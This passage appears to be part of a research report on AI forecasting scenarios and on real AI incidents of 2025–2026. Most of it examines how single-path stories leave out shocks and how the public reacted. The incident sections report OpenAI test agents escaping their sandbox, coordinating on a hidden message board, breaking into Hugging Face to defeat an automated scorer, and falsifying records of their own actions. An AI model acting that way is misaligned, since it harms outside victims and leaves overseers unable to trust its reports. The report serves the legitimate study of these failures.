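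The prediction about the public also fails. RAND's players saw people as a crowd to keep calm, as possible helpers and as a danger to useful machines, but not as a source of political pressure. The list of issues they raised doesn't include Congress or the next election. In the British scenarios, people do apply pressure by protesting and supporting populist parties, but they also use AI, lose jobs to it and become attached to it.

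In another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, earlier research and five tabletop exercises to examine how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of advanced AI. They thought governments were unlikely to manage those risks alone in time. This gives people outside government a role beyond panic or complaint, although companies and campaign groups have staff and strategies that the general public lacks.

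Organisers could test the effect of public pressure directly. In half the runs of Robot Insurgency, the second turn could include a poll showing that most Americans want AI data centres closed, along with news of crowds outside several of them. The other half would get the same turn without either. If the groups that saw them recommended closing more data centres, that would be some evidence that public anger can change what officials do. Four runs would be too few to tell, but RAND has run its exercises often enough to make the comparison practical.

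## Why single-path stories leave out most shocks

RAND's exercises open with a crisis because the players need something to respond to. A single-path story doesn't need one, and the usual way of writing such a story leaves out most crises, including some the writer thinks could easily happen.

### Choosing the likeliest step

In most-likely-path writing, the writer picks the most likely next step, treats it as settled, and moves on to the next period. A stock market crash therefore appears in the story only if, in some period, a crash is more likely than no crash.

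Choosing the most likely outcome for each period can leave out more shocks when the periods are shorter. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a crash in each month of 2027, whatever happened the month before. A writer who works month by month, as *AI 2027* does for that year, would decide against a crash all twelve times. But the chance of a crash during the year is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%, so a writer who treated the year as one period would include it. Redrafting can help, since someone reading the finished draft may notice that the year was oddly quiet, but they would then have to put the crash in a month when it probably wouldn't happen.

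The *AI 2027* team gave its own example in reply to "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", a reader's alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay advanced AI. If a crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest each had a 30% chance, each would probably not happen and so would stay out of the story. At least one of them probably would happen, though. The 30% was only for illustration, and the conclusion depends on how the shocks are related:

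| Relation between the shocks | None happens | At least one happens | All three happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 66% | 2.7% |
| Always occur together | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Never occur together | 10% | 90% | 0% |

If each of the three shocks has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%. Real shocks would probably overlap, because a war over Taiwan, whose factories supply most American AI chips, would likely crash the markets. If war and a crash always came together and unrest was independent of both, the chance of at least one shock would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The team's conclusion would still hold with that much overlap, but only barely.

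A calm story, with no shocks, can still be the best single guess. Suppose each of three shocks has a 30% chance of happening. If they are independent, the calm story has about a 34% chance, a story with only a crash has 15%, and a story with all three shocks has 2.7%. The calm story is then the most likely one, though it is still wrong about two times in three. If the shocks never occur together, however, the calm story has only a 10% chance, against 30% for a story with any one of the shocks. A writer comparing whole stories would then include a shock, while a writer considering each shock separately would still leave them all out, because each one probably won't happen.

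Less likely shocks add up in the same way. With ten independent kinds of shock at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Leaving out any one of them would be reasonable, since the odds against it are nine to one.

*AI 2027* partly acknowledges this problem in a footnote. In February 2027, AI rises to second on the US administration's list of priorities, behind "whatever crisis is happening at the time". The footnote lists an arms buildup around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home as possibilities. The authors evidently expected some crisis to occupy the White House but couldn't predict which one, so they left it unnamed and it doesn't affect the plot.

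### How missing shocks change the date

Most of these shocks would slow AI down, so a story that leaves them out tends to place events too early. The team gave this as part of the reason its median dates for advanced AI were later than 2027, its most likely year.

For example, suppose AGI arrives in 2027 if none of the three independent shocks happens, and in 2028, 2029 or 2030 with equal probability if any of them does. Then 2027 has a 34% chance and each later year has 22%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the running total passes 50% in that year. The two differ only because the length of the delay varies. If every shock delayed AGI by exactly one year, the most likely outcome would be one shock, at 44%, and the most likely year would also be 2028.

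Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast. Many readers missed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had recommended the project for funding, called *AI 2027* an attempt at a "baseline or median scenario". In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and pointed to the team's later medians, recalling that Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that plenty of other people also thought the team was confident about 2027. A date in a title is hard to qualify, though the *AI 2027* website did add a clarification in November 2025.

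The *AI 2027* team left out some shocks because it expected them to have little effect. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, estimated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge data centre by 15–17% or more. The team didn't dispute this, but replied that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. At that rate, growth makes up for a 17% rise in costs in about six weeks. The team conceded that a full recession might matter more, though it still expected exponential growth to continue. Its reasoning is stronger for tariffs than for a crash, because investors pay for much of the growth and a crash might persuade them to stop.

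### Secrecy, the cast and the plot

Low odds are a good explanation for why *AI 2027* has no war over Taiwan, but they only partly explain why AI itself causes so few public accidents in the scenario. Another reason is that OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models inside the company, so they can't harm customers. *AI 2027* acknowledges this assumption and defends it as a forecast.

*AI 2027* also acknowledges simplifying the industry. It uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and it expects even a small lead to widen as AI speeds up research. Harms objected in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the leading companies are close together and that ideas spread when researchers change jobs. The number of leaders also affects how likely a public accident is, which *AI 2027* doesn't address in its reasons for having one leader. If five companies had equally capable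 models and each had an independent 10% chance of a public accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single leader.

The choice of characters also leaves out shocks. *AI 2027* mostly follows researchers, executives and the President's advisers, while the public appears largely through approval ratings and poll shares. The scenario explains why Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain, but not why the public stays in the background. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that every concrete scenario "silently" settles who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced to. People can start a shock by going on strike, suing a company or refusing planning permission for a data centre, but the public in *AI 2027* mainly reacts to shocks. The main exception is the protest in Washington in late 2026, which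 doesn't affect what happens next.

Officials in *AI 2027* also behave fairly sensibly. A review in *Inference Magazine* quotes one of the scenario's authors as calling it "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". The reviewer thought it read more like a "backwards rationalisation" for a singularity. Harms thought it was a mistake to expect basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. The *AI 2027* team agreed that the quality of policy varied wildly, but took a recent reversal on letting China buy Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that the administration could take good advice on AI. That is some evidence, but it concerns only one decision. Many officials make many decisions over several years, so the chance that none of them is insane shrinks over time, as does the chance of avoiding a market crash.

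The plot also needs a turning point, because people outside have nothing to react to unless someone discovers Agent-4's scheming or leaks the memo. Suppose the writers thought there was a 55% chance that researchers would catch Agent-4, and the same chance that someone would then leak the memo. They would include each step because it was more likely than not, but the chance of both is only about 30%, the same as for the market crash they left out. The procedure therefore favours events that follow from the plot in small steps over events that come from outside it.

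The authors don't say that dramatic needs led them to include the leak, and they write that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. But they sometimes included events that weren't the most likely ones. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when the committee cuts off its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had considered it earlier and kept the scene because "there are a few possible ways it could make sense". That is a lower standard than choosing the most likely event, but a fair one for a scene in the slowdown ending, which is deliberately hopeful. Alexander was more direct about *AI 2040*, saying in Astral Codex Ten that the timing of its final burst of AI progress was "just for narrative flow".

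### In defence of a single path

Writing one detailed path exposes gaps in the writer's reasoning. *AI 2027* had to explain how a company could miss signs that its AI was plotting against it. Part of its explanation is that by 2027 AIs do much of their thinking in long lists of numbers that people can't read. It adds that if AIs still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be "much easier to notice" and the story should be more optimistic. Someone giving a general warning about deceptive AI might never have noticed how much depended on whether AIs reason in faithful English.

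Writing a single-path story tests only what the writer includes. For example, a writer who leaves out a market crash never has to work out who would pay for OpenBrain's data centres after one, or whether the government would take them over.

A specific path is also easier to score. Jan Kulveit bet the *AI 2027* team that its scenario would be less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. He pays $800 if it is at least as accurate as of April 2028, and the team pays him $100 if it isn't. The team breaks even on average if its chance of winning is about 11%. The team's blog post includes the joke that it was "basically giving money away", which taken literally implies an even lower chance.

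The AI Futures Project also asked readers of *AI 2027* for other paths, inviting them to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast enough to have substantially altered the story. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas to the original early on, wrote one such branch. But almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and few of the alternatives are likely to reach an audience that large.

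### Branches and dice

A branching story can include shocks that a single path leaves out, because it follows more than one outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* has five core scenarios, built mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control development. Each scenario splits into two paths, which makes ten endings, and each comes with a section on its assumptions.

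The number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. Three shocks that may or may not happen produce eight possible stories, and ten produce 1,024. Writers can develop only a handful, so they still have to choose which uncertainties to branch on. A set of stories is also harder to prove wrong than a single one. Someone who disagrees with *AI 2027* can name the month where it goes wrong, but an event that contradicts one of ten endings may fit another.

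The AI Futures Project's tabletop game produces a new path each time people play it. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another the chief of staff, and another the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

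Rolling dice solves this problem in games, because an event with a 30% chance happens in roughly 30% of them, whereas a story that follows the most likely path leaves it out. In Adler's account, dice decided the AI's values, but organisers could also roll for a market crash, a war and public unrest. If each had a 30% chance, about two-thirds of games would include at least one. The organisers would also need rules for how much each shock delays the next model. AI improved at the pace of *AI 2027* in the game Adler played, so without such a rule, a crash would frighten the players but not slow the AI.

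However, random shocks would make the results even harder to interpret, because thirty games would be too few to show whether the bad endings came from the crash, the AI's values or the person playing the President.

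## The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The record of real incidents contains only what somebody noticed and made public, whereas a scenario's author knows everything that happens in the story. The fullest record so far is of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task using tools such as a browser, with little human direction.) Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, although some OpenAI staff had seen agents escape weeks earlier.

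### May to early July: signs inside OpenAI

The chronology in OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, starts on May 8. During training, the company accidentally gave an agent the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet from online files without internet access. The agent failed to get online, but while trying it left a file in a system that supplied software to many other agents. A few days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the system became an unauthorised message board.

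By May 26, agents had used information from the message board to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed agents going online without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and using the board. The staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

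The agents had just gained administrator control of the software system, and on July 4 they crashed it by overloading it. Staff discovered the takeover the next day, took the system offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

It is hard to say when OpenAI knew, because different people there knew different things. The team in May and the responders in June had each seen part of the problem. But the company's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or the significance of the messages. That may explain why the tests restarted so soon. OpenAI may also have received a more general warning. The Stack relayed a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned the company that its approach to training could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident".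 OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### July 8 to 21: the victim speaks first

On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposed to be isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked from July 11 to 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

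Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely available one without restrictions. Both possibilities imply that an ordinary criminal was behind the attack.

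Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement by then, though accounts differ on which agency. The National (2026) noted that the post didn't name one. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it was the local police, while The Decoder wrote that it was the FBI, which declined to comment.

For five days, the public knew about the attack but not its source. Fortune (2026) reported on July 20 that people were paying even more attention to how Hugging Face had investigated it. The company had used a Chinese model because American models had refused to analyse the attack, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. At that stage, the story was partly about American safeguards being too strict.

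On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a later talk by OpenAI staff, recounts that Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

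OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21, in a post saying that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate about the activity in OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily think that OpenAI had also discovered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of that attack from Hugging Face's public announcement, and didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

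### Late July and August: the rest comes out

The first admission left many questions open. Booth listed some of them on July 24, including how long the agents had been running and whether they had worked together. On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline covering about 17,600 actions by the agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the timeline with the short update OpenAI added the next day. In that update, OpenAI did disclose that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services.

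On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff described the message board of May and June and the earlier escape. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported from the talk that staff hadn't noticed for weeks. On August 26, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and Wijk and colleagues published their 91-page analysis. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that an internal team had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in May, and that on-call staff had let the test continue in June.

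The public learned that OpenAI's models were behind the Hugging Face hack one day after OpenAI worked this out, but learned of the June alert after 60 days and of the May sightings after roughly three months. By July 20 the attack was public and Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. The quick admission is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if no victim had come forward. In OpenAI's favour, it later volunteered the earlier escapes, and on July 20 it had disclosed a separate case in which it shut down an internal model that had escaped its test environment.

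### A limited harm

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets its users download, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI was also affected, since its agents could read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in its own systems. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

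Nobody was hurt, and the agents were cautious in at least one respect. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face observed that whenever the agents tried a destructive command in its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Booth pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to notice the attack, as a technology company with an AI-assisted security team, yet it took several days to detect it and longer to trace its source.

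### Misalignment, poor security or both?

Many headlines said that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, and several computer scientists objected. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the AI had been doing what it was asked to do and had cheated. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University made a similar point in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He compared the models to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. The dog will go to the park down the road if the easiest ball to find is there. Newport argued that systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get round restrictions and hack into servers, so the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

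The case against OpenAI's security is strong. The company had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made isolating the test environment more important. But the environment was connected to a service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, told Booth that it was therefore never truly sealed off. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. ExploitGym also included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and agents stuck on those tasks did most of the cheating. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

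Others thought the models' conduct was a problem in itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI deception-testing company Apollo Research, said that breaking into an outside firm was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, described the episode as misalignment, though not the worst form of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told her that the models had stuck to the goal they were given and showed no sign of scheming or trying to mislead users.

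These comments date from July, when outsiders knew little about what the agents had been doing, and the August investigation weakens some of them. The common explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's report still describes them as looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting that they had cheated.

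The agents' recorded reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% soon joined in. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. Buckley's dog, which only wants its ball, is a poor model of this behaviour because it wouldn't give up the ball to help other dogs get theirs.

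The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In every case they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to trick the automated scorer, not a person. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about users therefore mostly holds, but a person who relied on a falsified record would still be misled.

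OpenAI concluded that the incident "reflects misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It found that training had encouraged the behaviour. Agents were sometimes rewarded for getting round a broken or missing tool by exploiting their surroundings, and over one training run agents did this more and more often. To support calling the scenario an outlier, the company reported that the models' tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That would be a large improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the starting rate. If 2% of agents misbehaved in the test, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.02%, or ten agents in every 50,000.

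The evidence supports both explanations, which are compatible because the breach needed both failures. The models couldn't have reached Hugging Face if the test computers had been physically cut off from other networks, and they would have stayed inside despite the security flaws if they had respected the limits of the test. The breach was misalignment in the sense that the models used means OpenAI didn't intend, and it was a loss-of-control incident because OpenAI failed to stop them before they did harm. OpenAI could still find the models and shut them down, so the loss of control was less severe than if a model had copied itself somewhere out of reach.

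A company can cut its tests off from the internet, but it can't do that to an agent whose job is to book flights or update a customer's website. For such agents, it needs a model that stays within its limits or a monitor that catches it when it doesn't. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable.

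### Five other incidents

The six questions are harder to answer for some other incidents, often because it is unclear what part AI played in the harm. The technology outages of November 2026 are the extreme case. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest ones were linked or that criminals had caused them.

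AI may still have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding security flaws faster, organisations are hurrying to fix them, and hurried fixes can break things. If a rushed patch takes down a bank's website, an investigator will find the faulty patch but may have no reason to ask how the original security flaw was found.

| | Espionage using Claude | Grok's offensive posts | Grok's sexualised images | Deaths linked to chatbots | Technology outages |
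|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Anthropic's report, November 2025 | July 2025 | Early 2026 | Lawsuits since 2024 | November 2026 |
| Kind of event | Attack by state-linked hackers, with AI doing most of the work | Misalignment after a change to the chatbot's instructions | Misuse by users, which the product allowed | Harmful conversations, according to the families | Accidents; no evidence of a cyberattack |
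| Harm | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | Abuse of the women and children pictured | Deaths, including those of teenagers | Lost email, banking delays, grounded flights |
| First to know | Anthropic | Users of X | People in the pictures and other users of X | Families | Customers and operators |
| Disclosure route | Company report, about two months after detection | Posts that anyone could see | Public posts, then victims and journalists | Lawsuits and journalists | Harm that anyone could see |
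| Reaction and measure | A US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify | A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok; regulators opened investigations | Bereaved parents testified to the US Senate | Jokes, conspiracy theories and panic buying; no figure |
| What changed | Anthropic banned the accounts and improved detection | xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instructions | X restricted the editing of images of real people | New parental controls and age limits | Operators restored services |

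How quickly the public learned of each incident depended heavily on where the AI was working. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its replies on the social network X, so the public saw its praise of Hitler almost as soon as the first witnesses did. Only the hackers and Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude. The targets might have noticed a break-in but could not have known that an AI had carried out most of it, and Anthropic decided when to tell the public.

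Conversations with a chatbot are private too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, later found his exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI has denied responsibility. A family that never unlocked the phone would not have had this evidence. A lawsuit makes a family's allegations public, but a settlement can end it before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

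The most obvious label would be misleading for two of the incidents. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) already had "AI-driven outages" in its headline in November, and it also reported the panic buying. The buying shows that people were alarmed, but someone stocking up because the banks might fail is not necessarily worried about AI. With the sexualised images, Grok was mostly doing what its users asked, and the failure was that xAI had released a product that would do it.

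### What the record leaves out

The five incidents in the table all attracted attention well beyond the AI industry, and together they cover attacks, accidents, misuse and misbehaviour by AI. They are not a representative sample, so the fact that two involve Grok doesn't show that Grok causes 40% of AI incidents. Grok's failures are especially easy to notice and report because it posts in public and xAI's owner is famous.

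Many known incidents are missing too. In the weeks after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during tests, and Meta disclosed one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that both companies attributed their models' internet access to a mistake by the same contractor, Irregular. The British government's AI Security Institute described a test in which one of Anthropic's models created fake online profiles to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

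The timing of these disclosures makes trends hard to read. Several incidents became public within about three weeks, although they had happened over the preceding months. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in July and August 2026, partly because companies had started reporting them. It would show little in June, when agents at OpenAI were already exchanging messages and escaping.

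Outsiders sometimes reveal incidents that an AI company has not disclosed. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an anonymous wiki page and so a weak source, describes a single hacker who used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets. The security firm Gambit Security revealed the campaign after recovering the attacker's own materials, but this kind of discovery depends on the attacker being careless or unlucky.

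There are reasons to think some incidents stayed secret, though their number is unknown. An OpenAI employee told Booth that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while". California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, the laws apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face breach was far below those thresholds, so those laws did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

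A company also can't disclose what it hasn't detected. OpenAI missed an attack involving about 700 of its own agents and learned of it because the victim had good monitoring and chose to publish. If the agents had broken into a small business with no security staff, OpenAI might still have investigated its own systems on July 19 and found the victim's credentials, as it did with some of the other accounts. Without that alert, quite possibly nobody would have known.

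Even the Hugging Face record is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the events of July 7 to 13, and didn't check the claims in the company's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their analysis, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The investigators' main source was also slightly unreliable because the agents had been falsifying records.

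Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The instructions matter to the dispute over misalignment because an agent that ignores an explicit order to stay inside the test is more worrying than one that never received such an order. Investigators with legal powers may eventually obtain them. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported in November that Delaware's Department of Justice had subpoenaed OpenAI.

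## Public, company and government reactions through 2026

Gallup's monthly surveys allow a comparison of public opinion before and after OpenAI's admission on July 21. Gallup finished its July interviews on July 19 and began the next round on August 3. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, so a few people in the July survey may have heard of it, but they couldn't have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

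### The most important problem, month by month

Gallup's closest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". The monthly figures in the table come from Gallup's running results and from *Values and Beliefs* (2026), which goes back to late 2025. The table includes inflation and immigration for scale.

| Survey | Computers/technology | Inflation | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1% | 11% | 19% |
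| January 2026 | under 0.5% | 11% | 10% |
| February | under 0.5% | 8% | 20% |
| March | under 0.5% | 10% | 14% |
| April | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| May | under 0.5% | 15% | 8% |
| June | under 0.5% | 14% | 9% |
| July (before the admission) | under 0.5% | 11% | 12% |
| August (after) | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| September (after) | 1% | 13% | 10% |

The apparent doubling in mentions of AI after the breach may be a tiny change. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, or from four people to six in a sample of 1,000, would look the same in the table. The category had also reached 1% in December and April, months before OpenAI's admission.

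The comparison is much better at ruling out a large reaction. Gallup's four-percentage-point margin of error applies to answers that about half the sample gives. For an answer near 1%, the margin is about one point. If the breach had led 5% of Americans to name AI, about 50 people in a sample of 1,000 would have done so, and Gallup would have noticed. Mentions of unemployment and jobs also barely changed, from 1% in July to 2% in August and 1% in September.

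The September survey is the harder test of the two because it began six days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their long reports. Even so, the share stayed at 1%.

Gallup's question can't detect a smaller change, because people who grow more worried about AI may still name inflation first. It also can't separate the effect of the breach from the effects of other events between the surveys. Mentions of inflation rose by five points in August, and slightly more people might have named AI in a month when prices bothered them less.

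By the next survey after the election, Americans were more concerned about prices. EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country’s Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents named inflation and 16% named the broader economy between November 4 and 19. The article gives no figure for AI.

### Worry without priority

Many people were already worried about AI before July but didn't treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

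That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. The other 4% who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons. Some voters who expect extinction may see nothing a politician could do about it. Others may not believe the answer they gave the pollster firmly enough to act on it.

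Polls from the autumn found high levels of concern:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September 30, found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- An AP-NORC poll, which Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on October 8, put the share who think so at 64%.
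- In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Differences between these polls and older ones may come from the wording of the questions rather than the breach. Earlier in 2026, for example, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. But YouGov asked about any technology actually ending humanity, while Quinnipiac asked about AI as a potential threat. It is much easier to be concerned about a potential threat, so people could have given both answers without changing their minds.

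Questions with an earlier value are safer to compare, though the gap between surveys is often long.

| Question | Earlier | Latest | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 | +7 |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | +19 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | −1 |
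| Americans who think AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | +8 since 2025, −1 since 2023 |

The extinction figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If the breach had been the main cause of the increase, conservatives would probably have become more worried too, since they could read the same news. Liberals may have reacted more strongly to the breach, but a three-year gap allows many other explanations, including changes in what each party's politicians say about AI.

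The last row comes from Gallup's (2026) research with Bentley University. The public warmed to AI after 2023 and then cooled again, so a comparison that starts in 2025 shows only the cooling. In 2026, 52% still thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

Saad's finding about obsolete jobs shows the clearest recent increase, because Gallup asked workers the same question a year apart. But fear about work was already widespread in February 2026, five months before the breach became known. YouGov (2026) found that month that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that 58% had little or no trust in AI.

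The breach also doesn't match people's worries very well. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone who mainly fears criminals using AI might not see the breach as an example of that, because nobody ordered it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans, despite their worries, wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. Quinnipiac's 86% for safety standards suggests broad support, but it is easy to favour standards when no cost is mentioned. Support might be lower if respondents were told that the standards would delay a new medical treatment by a year.

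People may also have been reacting to warnings about AI rather than to incidents, and some may never have heard of an AI break-in. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a series of warnings about AI's risks during one week in September. In the United States, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thought AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other dangers had added to people's anxiety (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

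None of this measures OpenAI's own reputation. The *AI 2027* team cited a net approval of −24, but that figure dates from April 2025, more than a year before the breach, so it can't show whether the admission hurt the company.

### What companies and regulators did

The AI companies' clearest response to the breach was to disclose more. OpenAI published its technical report, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed hacks by their own models. After a victim spoke first, companies had good reason to search old test records and publish what they found before someone else did. It's hard to tell how long this openness will last, because disclosing an incident hurts a company less when its rivals are doing the same.

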